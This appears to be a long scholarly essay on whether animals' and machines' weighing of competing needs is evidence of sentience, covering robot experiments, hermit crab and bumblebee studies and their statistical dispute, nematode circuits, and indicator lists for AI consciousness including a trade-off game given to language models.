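Cabanac took the idea that trade-offs need a currency from McFarland and Sibly's 1975 paper. They reasoned that a trade-off has to take every relevant motivational variable into account, so the mechanism must lie at "a point of convergence in the motivational organization". If such a point exists, pleasure could be the currency used there.

Spurrett objects that McFarland and Sibly assume this meeting point instead of showing that it exists. An animal's needs have to share one body, but it doesn't follow that a single mechanism compares them all before the body moves. In the Brussels robots, the competing influences met only at the wheels, and no part of the robot compared a value for charging with a value for knocking boxes.

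In the commentary *Postcard from inside the black box*, Spurrett (2025) insists that all tendencies to behave compete for the same finite set of degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a body can move. Every theory of motivation must therefore account for the economic side of action selection. One can accept this and still doubt that there is a single meeting point. A zebra can't walk towards the grass and towards the water at once, but it can chew and turn its ears towards a noise while it walks. One tendency could therefore win control of its legs while another wins control of its ears.

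Convergence would not single out pleasure in any case. Spurrett remarks on the "striking variety" of quantities that researchers have seriously proposed as determining the choice between options, including biological fitness as well as pleasure and pain.

### Choices that no ancestor faced

Cabanac's volunteers had to weigh a video game against a cold room, a choice none of their ancestors faced. The d·r·k rule doesn't cover this choice, because playing the game doesn't reduce any deficit in the state space. Something has to give the game a value on the same scale as the cold. This is probably the best reason to think that people and animals have more than a built-in rule.

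Budaev and colleagues (2019), in *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective*, make a general argument of this kind. Fixed responses, such as a fish darting away from a sudden movement, work well in situations that recur with little change. But an animal that relied on a table of responses would need an enormous one. If it distinguished ten levels of each relevant factor, two factors would require 100 entries and ten factors would require ten billion.

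Budaev and colleagues propose that an animal has "survival circuits" for needs such as feeding and avoiding danger. The circuits compete, and the winner determines the state of the whole animal. The strength of that state, which they call arousal, also controls attention. A terrified fish ignores food almost completely, while a slightly nervous one can still take it into account. The animal can also rerun a circuit without acting, to predict how hungry it would be after eating each of several foods. It then chooses the food that would leave it with the least arousal. Budaev and colleagues describe arousal as a "common subjective currency".

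Budaev and colleagues use "subjective" in a modest sense, although their account sounds close to Cabanac's. They call the animal's model of the world subjective because it comes from that animal's own experience and state. They define self-awareness, in its elementary form, as the ability to assess one's own internal state and use the result in making decisions. A robot that checks its battery before setting out comes close to meeting this definition, and their own animals are computer simulations. McFarland's definition is much stricter because it requires the agent to know that it is the one having the experience.

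The argument about enormous tables is also weaker against McFarland than it seems, because an agent that multiplies cues by deficits doesn't need a table. With ten needs, it calculates ten products. Cabanac argued for pleasure by likening it to a calculator's multiplication function, which saves storing the answer to every possible multiplication. But that saving comes from having a general way to calculate values, which an automaton can also have.

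The multiplication rule has no way to add the game to its list. A learning agent could add it if playing led to something the agent already valued, or if its designer had given it a need that play satisfies, as Cos and colleagues did when they gave their simulated agent a variable for restlessness. McFarland thought that a robot could learn to adjust its values, but only on the basis of some immutable values it had from the start. Dennett objected that engineers could build a robot that could give up even those, though it might be unwise to. If Dennett is right, a robot's list of things worth trading need not stay within limits set by its designer. Neither kind of robot would have to feel the value of the game to weigh it against the cold.

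### A robot with a pleasure signal

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a robot something like pleasure and measured the effect. They used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an arena two metres square, with red balls as food and green balls as drink. The robot's deficits in energy and hydration rose steadily, and it "died" if either reached 100. Each bite or sip reduced the corresponding deficit by 10.

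The robot calculated the strength of each motivation from the deficit and the cue, which was the apparent size of the largest matching ball in view:

motivation = deficit × (1 + α × cue)

Unlike the cue-deficit product, this does not fall to zero when the robot sees nothing, so a hungry robot will still look for food. The number α determines how much the sight of a ball counts. In some runs Lewis and Cañamero fixed it, and in others it depended on the level of a simulated pleasure hormone. The hormone jumped when things improved for the robot, as they did at each bite, and then fell back towards a low background level, losing half of the excess every 3.3 seconds.

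Suppose the robot has a food deficit of 40 with no food in sight, and it is drinking from a ball whose cue is 1. At the background hormone level, α is 0.1, and the robot will leave to look for food when its water deficit falls below about 36. Just after a sip, the hormone raises α to about 0.26, which prolongs this beneficial activity until the water deficit falls below about 32.

Lewis and Cañamero ran each version ten times in an easy arena, with both resources in plain view, and ten times in a harder one, with a box in the middle and the food and drink in separate areas. They measured discomfort on a scale where 100 means death. All the robots in the easy arena survived the full six minutes.

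| Value of α | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in ten runs, divided arena |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

The robot with the hormone did better than the one with the lowest fixed α and worse than the other two. Lewis and Cañamero point out that they had not tuned the hormone for best performance. They think its advantage is flexibility. With a fixed α, a robot that persists longer at a resource is also more easily distracted by a ball it doesn't urgently need. The hormone level is high while the robot is consuming something and low while it is searching, so the robot can persist without being so easily distracted.

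In a third experiment, the arena contained six food balls and only two drink balls, and some robots got an extra burst of hormone whenever they drank, regardless of how much it reduced their thirst. In ten runs, one of these robots died, compared with four of those without the extra burst, and average discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1. Robots in this arena spent most of their lives thirstier than they were hungry, and the extra pleasure partly corrected this imbalance. The deaths are too few to prove much, because a difference in deaths at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten if the extra hormone had no effect.

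Attaching the extra pleasure to the plentiful food made the imbalance slightly worse, but it also reduced discomfort to 52.2, which Lewis and Cañamero had not expected. The robot ate for longer and so became thirstier, and when it reached a drink, it drank for longer too.

The pleasure signal affected how well the robot looked after itself, but the robot did not use it as a common currency. It compared hunger with thirst by the strength of the two motivations. The hormone that acted as the pleasure signal changed how much visible balls counted towards both motivations, but the robot never chose a course because it expected more hormone from it, whereas animals in Cabanac's theory choose by adding up and comparing pleasure. The signal instead encouraged the robot to carry on with whatever was going well. If pleasure works that way in rats, it could help to keep them alive even if they do not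 use it to weigh food against cold.

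## Trade-offs as evidence of sentience: the debate of the 2020s

If a robot can weigh its needs without feeling anything, a crab's sensible trade-off may be evidence that the crab feels, but it can't prove it. Suppose someone thinks a crab is as likely as not to be sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. They give a sentient crab a 90 per cent chance of making a certain trade-off and an insentient crab a 60 per cent chance. If the crab makes the trade-off, their estimate that it is sentient should rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If they had thought an insentient crab just as likely to make it as a sentient one, their estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Much of the debate has therefore been about how easily a creature without feelings can make trade-offs.

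In 2020 the British government asked Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to lead a study of which animals it should consider sentient. According to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, Birch's team developed eight criteria, and their work led Britain to recognise octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. *The edge of sentience in animals*, a blog post on Birch's ideas, lists motivational trade-offs as the fifth criterion. An animal meets this criterion if it can flexibly decide to endure something harmful for a good enough reward. Other criteria include having receptors for harmful stimuli, behaving differently after a painkiller and protecting an injured part of the body.

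Part of the case for this criterion comes from Cabanac. If animals compare their needs on a common scale of pleasure and pain, an animal that compares its needs well probably feels both. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 paper on crows and their relatives, calls trade-offs perhaps the strongest evidence that an animal experiences things as good or bad for it.

The biologist Robert Elwood had a more modest reason, which was that a response to harm isn't just a reflex if it depends on the animal's other needs. A reflex should be the same whatever those needs are, just as a doctor's hammer makes a knee jerk whether or not the patient is hungry.

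### Crabs and bees

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. Elwood and Mirjam Appel fitted shells to shock the abdomen of the crab inside, and slowly raised the voltage. As Elwood recounts in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the crabs first flinched at about the same voltage in both kinds of shell, which suggests a reflex, but they abandoned the less preferred shells at a lower voltage. In a second experiment, every crab got ten shocks of the same strength, 20 seconds apart, and more crabs left the less preferred shells. Crabs were also less likely to leave when the water smelled of a predator, according to *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*.

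The design is neat because the same shock makes the crab flinch regardless of the shell's value, while whether the crab leaves depends on that value. However, the crab feels the shell and smells the water during the shock, so signals from its senses could compete directly, without the crab remembering or evaluating anything.

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tried to exclude this possibility. They let 41 bumblebees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders, two marked pink and two yellow. The feeders of one colour always held 40 per cent sugar water. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. At first all the feeders were at room temperature. After a break, the experimenters heated the first pair to 55 °C, hot enough to be harmful.

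A bee can't tell how sweet unscented sugar water is without tasting it, so before landing, the bees had to rely on what they had learned about colours and positions. They seemed to learn, as the average number of times they landed without feeding fell from 2.45 on their first trip to 1.09 on their last.

When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating two of them cut that pair's share of the bees' feeding from 50 to 30 per cent. The bees tolerated the heat more when the cool feeders held weaker sugar water.

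This pattern is less informative than it looks, because a bee with completely fixed values would also produce it. Suppose every ten-point advantage in sugar triples the odds that a bee chooses the 40 per cent feeder, and heat always cuts those odds to three-sevenths of what they were:

| Sugar in the alternative feeder | Choices of the 40% feeder, unheated | Choices of the 40% feeder, heated | Fall in percentage points |
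|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| 20% | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| 30% | 75% | 56% | 19 |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 20 |

These imaginary bees seem to tolerate more heat as the alternative gets worse, but heat changes the odds by the same factor in every row. To show that the bees' valuation is flexible, the experimenters need to find an interaction, meaning that heat changes the odds by a different factor at different sugar levels.

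Gibbons and colleagues reported a statistical interaction in their bee data. If there were no real interaction, chance would produce one at least as large about one time in thirty (p = 0.033, corrected from 0.039). Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University re-analysed the data in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees* and found no support for the conclusion Gibbons and colleagues had drawn. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the statistical model should let individual bees differ in how strongly heat affects them. Read and Nityananda used a simpler model without those individual differences.

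In 2026, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues replied in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* that the bees differed greatly in their response to heat, and that a model allowing for this fits the data much better. They had left out nine bees that showed no preference for the sweeter feeders before the heating. With those nine included, the p-value was 0.037, and when they removed one influential bee it was 0.041. Read and Nityananda (2026) then replied with *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating the response to harm in bees*. It seems right for the model to allow for differences between bees, but with 32 bees and a result this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, a larger repeat of the experiment would be more useful than another model.

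Gibbons and colleagues also ran a memory test on other bees, with cool feeders that held only water. The bees still tended to avoid the colour of the feeders that had been hot, unless those feeders had also been much sweeter. Only ten bees took part, so the result is encouraging at best.

Both groups agree that a relevant trade-off should rely on internal representations and show an interaction. McFarland's automata could plausibly meet both conditions. Spier and McFarland's simulated agent in the Skinner box used learned values to make its choices, and the effect of each value depended on the size of the deficit.

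### Weighing in real time

Brown and Birch begin by setting aside most trade-offs, since many result from natural selection rather than from a decision by the animal. In harsher climates, for example, chickadees seem to have evolved better spatial memory but less flexible thinking. Zebra finch parents call to their eggs in a way that signals the temperature of the nest, and the chicks later grow and beg accordingly. This can be explained without supposing that the chicks compared anything.

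A fixed rule can also produce a trade-off. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. In some species, the wasp seems to leave with a probability that depends on how many hosts it has met in the patch, rather than by feeling a growing urge to move on. On average, this rule comes close to the best schedule for the species' habitat, although the wasp does not represent the costs and benefits.

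In a motivational trade-off, by contrast, representing and balancing the options helps produce the behaviour at the time. Brown and Birch think it is more reasonable to suppose that feelings play a part in such a process than in the wasp's rule. They then consider three objections to treating even these trade-offs as evidence of sentience.

The first objection is that nobody has shown that motivational trade-offs need consciousness. They require processing in a central nervous system, but much of this processing is unconscious in people, such as the early stages of vision and the control of posture. Brown and Birch largely accept this. They reply that trade-offs do refute the view that insects are reflex machines, and that sceptics must now argue that insects have the wrong kind of central processing. But they admit that refuting poorly informed sceptics is not the same as convincing well-informed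 people who are undecided.

Brown and Birch point to two kinds of research that could help show whether trade-offs are evidence of sentience. One would test whether species that make trade-offs also tend to pass other proposed tests of sentience, such as learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time. The other would test whether people can trade off rewards and harms just as well without being conscious of them. Researchers have done this kind of work on vision, for instance with people who respond correctly to objects they say they can't see. Brown and Birch are not sure anyone has tried it with trade-offs, and it would be hard because researchers disagree about whether unconscious feelings are possible.

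The human experiment seems the more useful of the two. If people balance pain against money equally well when they feel neither, the argument from trade-offs would be much weaker. A correlation among markers would be harder to interpret, because larger brains might produce all the markers with or without feeling.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The second objection is based on experiments with the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Experimenters put a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose, both of which harm the worm, between it and a source of diacetyl, an odour that usually means food. The worm is more likely to cross when the odour is stronger and less likely when the barrier is more concentrated. It is also more likely to cross if it hasn't eaten for a few hours.

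Biologists have mapped every neuron in this animal, so they can explain in some detail how it does this. One or two pairs of neurons detect each substance. The odour favours going forward and the fructose favours turning back. The worm does whichever has the larger weighted total. In some cases two sensory neurons and one neuron that receives signals from both are enough for the decision.

Hunger changes the weights by suppressing a feedback loop that, in a well-fed worm, strengthens the warning about fructose. Suppose the odour pushes the worm forward with a strength of 5 and the fructose pushes it back with a strength of 4. If the worm is well fed, the loop raises the 4 to 6 and the worm turns back. If it is hungry, the fructose's push stays at 4 and the worm crosses.

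Brown and Birch would not drop a test of sentience just because this worm passes it, since nobody can be certain that the worm isn't sentient. But they think the mechanism behind its trade-offs supports the sceptics. The worm adds up attractions and aversions. Diacetyl is a smell, not a food, but nothing suggests that the worm represents the food as distinct from the smell, or that it represents its own hunger as well as responding to it. Brown and Birch conclude that some trade-offs are better evidence of sentience than others, depending on the mechanism.

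The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs draws a harsher conclusion in a commentary in *Animal Sentience*. Brembs argues that when worms appear to weigh hunger against the risk of drying out, the "trade-off" reduces to a single inhibitory synapse, a connection through which one neuron quietens another, once we know the circuit. In the second example, a male fruit fly keeps courting despite a threat. As courtship goes on, rising dopamine activity progressively suppresses the neurons that detect threats. On this account, the fly persists because its valuation has changed, not because it has weighed sex against danger. Brembs expects neurobiologists to find more such cases, and warns that as they do, any criterion that classifies behaviour could be defined away.

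Birch could reply that a choice can involve weighing even if it can be fully explained by its parts. The balance beam that followed the d·r·k rule consisted only of weights and a pivot, yet it compared two products. A complete account of how a person decides whether to take a painful treatment would presumably describe only synapses too. The worm's circuit counts against it because it does so little. Birch could also stop treating the worm's behaviour as evidence of sentience but still count the bees', since the bees' choices depended on learned colours and the worm's response to the barrier requires nothing comparable.

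The fly is a harder case for both sides. A change in valuation still changes how much things count for the fly, so a trade-off may have taken place. But Brembs is right that an observer who saw only a fly courting despite danger would not know which kind of process was responsible. For most animals, nobody has a wiring diagram of the nervous system, and if the mechanism matters as much as Brown and Birch say, behaviour alone will often not settle the question.

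### Does pain help an animal choose?

The third objection reverses Cabanac's theory. In an earlier commentary, Simon Brown argued that pain may make trade-offs harder because it captures attention and crowds out competing needs. Someone who has just stubbed a toe is poorly placed to work out whether to run for an appointment. A patient who knows about a medical problem only from a scan may well choose a treatment more wisely than one whose problem hurts.

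Experiments give this some support. Pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at keeping track of letters on a screen. People in pain also take more risks, care more about immediate rewards, and give too much weight to ending the pain they are in.

Brown and Birch reply that pain might hinder careful reasoning and still be essential to an older and faster way of choosing, in which feelings simply push the animal about. They go on to list seven ways in which an animal might settle a conflict:

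| Mechanism | How the animal settles the conflict | Does it involve feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers its feelings together with other information | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels, imagines or remembers several things at once, and their relative strength decides | Yes |
| Attention capture | Needs compete to become conscious, and the one it comes to feel drives its action | Yes |
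| Affectively learned habits | Past feelings have trained a habit | Yes, during learning |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress one another | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has trained a habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | An inherited, inflexible rule responds to particular inputs | No |

Cabanac's theory corresponds to automatic affective competition, and Brembs's fly looks like a case of capture, either felt or unfelt.

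Brown and Birch suggest experiments to separate these mechanisms. If pain captures attention more strongly than the memory of pain does, bees might require more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose one from a distance. An animal in pain might also do worse at a demanding task. These experiments are good for distinguishing capture from habit or deliberation, but less good for distinguishing felt from unfelt capture, because both could produce the same shift in how much sugar the bee requires. Lewis and Cañamero's Nao robot, whose hormone was only a number, changed its trade-off between food and drink after every sip.

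The cue-deficit rule partly fits both sides of Brown and Birch's distinction. A robot that follows it never changes the rule, and in this it resembles the parasitoid wasp. But the wasp's rule converts a count of hosts into a probability of leaving, while the robot represents its need for energy and its need to work, scales each by the present opportunity, and compares them when it chooses. Brown and Birch say a motivational trade-off requires this kind of comparison. The rule is therefore motivational by their definition, although it belongs with the fixed decision rules in their table. They treat whether a rule is fixed and whether it weighs anything as the same question, but a designer can build a fixed rule that weighs needs. If so, real-time weighing is not enough to suggest sentience.

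They don't claim that it is. They think a trade-off counts for more when the animal:

- connects what is good or bad for it with a representation of things in the world around it
- combines information from several senses, or from different times
- makes the trade-off in a way that interacts with its attention and memory
- has a fast, central way of deciding that takes over from other ways as the stimulus becomes more intense

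The basic cue-deficit robot does poorly by this standard. It works from current sensor readings, and nothing takes over its other processes when its battery is nearly empty. But it combines an external cue with an internal deficit, which is slightly more than the worm does. Brown and Birch judge that the trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features and that the worm's have none. The trade-offs in those five groups of animals are therefore some evidence of sentience, though far from conclusive.

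A narrower marker can be useful even if many sentient animals lack it. Suppose 60 per cent of sentient animals would make a trade-off with all these features, but only 20 per cent of insentient ones would. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that an animal was sentient should become 75 per cent confident on finding such a trade-off, compared with 60 per cent for the looser test on the crab. Nobody knows the real percentages, and engineers may be able to build robots with each of these features in turn.

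### Robots that behave like insects

In *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, the physiologist Shelley Adamo (2019) had already used robots to question what insect behaviour shows. One robot in her review had to feed and avoid a predator. When it detected signs of the predator, it accepted only high-quality food and left the poorer food it normally took. Another, a robot rat programmed with "discomfort" when wet, learned to solve the same water maze that psychologists give to real rats.

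So far this is the argument from robots applied to insects, and it is sound within its limits. Adamo adds an argument about energy. Neurons use a lot of it, and even 100 extra neurons for feeling pain would increase the energy use of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 100,000 neurons, by 0.1 per cent. Judging by robots, fairly simple circuits can produce useful behaviour without subjective experience. Evolution should therefore favour the circuits that use less energy, so insects probably don't feel pain.

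This goes further than the evidence, because it assumes that feeling is an extra part that an animal can leave out while keeping everything else. If feeling comes with a certain way of combining memory, need and danger, an insect that already combines them that way needs no further resources to feel. The robots also don't show how many neurons an animal would need, since a program that takes a few lines on a computer chip may need many neurons or very few.

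Adamo's anatomical evidence is more direct. In people, pain depends on a large network that joins sensation, emotion, memory and thought. Insects process harmful stimuli in two parts of the brain, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, which are not directly connected. A honey bee's mushroom bodies can contain 170,000 neurons but have only a few hundred that carry signals out. In navigating ants, the mushroom bodies may send the central complex little more than a signal of how attractive a direction is.

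A brain that reduces its memories to a signal of attraction would have something like a common currency, one that needs little processing. That might be enough to produce the bees' trade-off. As Adamo argues, it would not be much like human pain, although she allows that a simpler network might support a more modest experience.

In *Could a robot feel pain?*, the roboticist Amanda Sharkey (2024) compares machines with animals on the full range of scientific criteria for pain and finds that robots meet few of them. They lack a nervous system, for example, and painkillers do not work on them. This somewhat helps those who defend trade-offs as evidence of sentience. Hermit crabs that have received an electric shock also tend the wound, inspect the shell, and remain more willing to change shells for a day afterwards, and no engineer designed them to imitate an animal in pain. The robots show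 that a single behaviour is weak evidence, but they are less of a problem for a case that rests on many.

### Competing goals on the indicator list

Designers can train a machine to pass almost any behavioural test, so some researchers look at how a system works instead. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) used prominent scientific theories of consciousness to derive a list of properties to look for in AI systems. One of them is agency. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces their description of it, "Learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals", with the qualification "especially where this involves flexible responsiveness to competing goals".

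The word "especially" implies that a system can have the property with only one goal, though competing goals make the case stronger. Learning is part of the basic requirement. The cue-deficit robot responds flexibly to competing goals but learns nothing, so it lacks the property. A program that learned by trial and error to collect cans, and never had to refuel, would have the basic form. Keramati and Gutkin's agents, which learn from a fall in their drive, can have both the basic form and the stronger one.

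The list therefore treats weighing needs as weaker evidence of sentience than the animal researchers do. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains some of the reasoning. Most of the theories that Butlin and colleagues surveyed refer to agency in some way, and one of them, which ties consciousness to an open-ended capacity for learning, requires flexible goals or values. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses nearly the same wording but calls the property "minimal agency", which suggests that having it should prove little. The 2025 revision of the list, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), likewise uses indicators to adjust the estimated probability that a system is conscious. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* goes further, arguing that we should remain undecided even about a machine with every property on the list.

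Researchers have also tried the trade-off test on language models. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling and colleagues gave nine models a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The instructions said that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, and the researchers varied its intensity. In another version, choosing 2 brought pleasure. Four of the models mostly chose 3 until the pain or pleasure reached a certain level, and then mostly switched. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain. Command R+ was the only model to make trade-offs in all four versions of the game, but it went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues did not intend the game as a test for or against sentience. A model could have learned from human writing that people give up small gains to avoid severe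 pain. The penalty was also only a sentence in the instructions, so in McFarland's terms the models had no deficit that choosing 3 could worsen.

The tested models are now old, but newer ones raise the same difficulty about whose goals they pursue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act on their own, notes that reinforcement learning satisfies the basic form of the agency indicator, but that the goals come from outside the system. McFarland's autonomous robot, by contrast, derived its goals from its own state. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, treats valuation, in both animals and machines, as something researchers can study separately from feeling.
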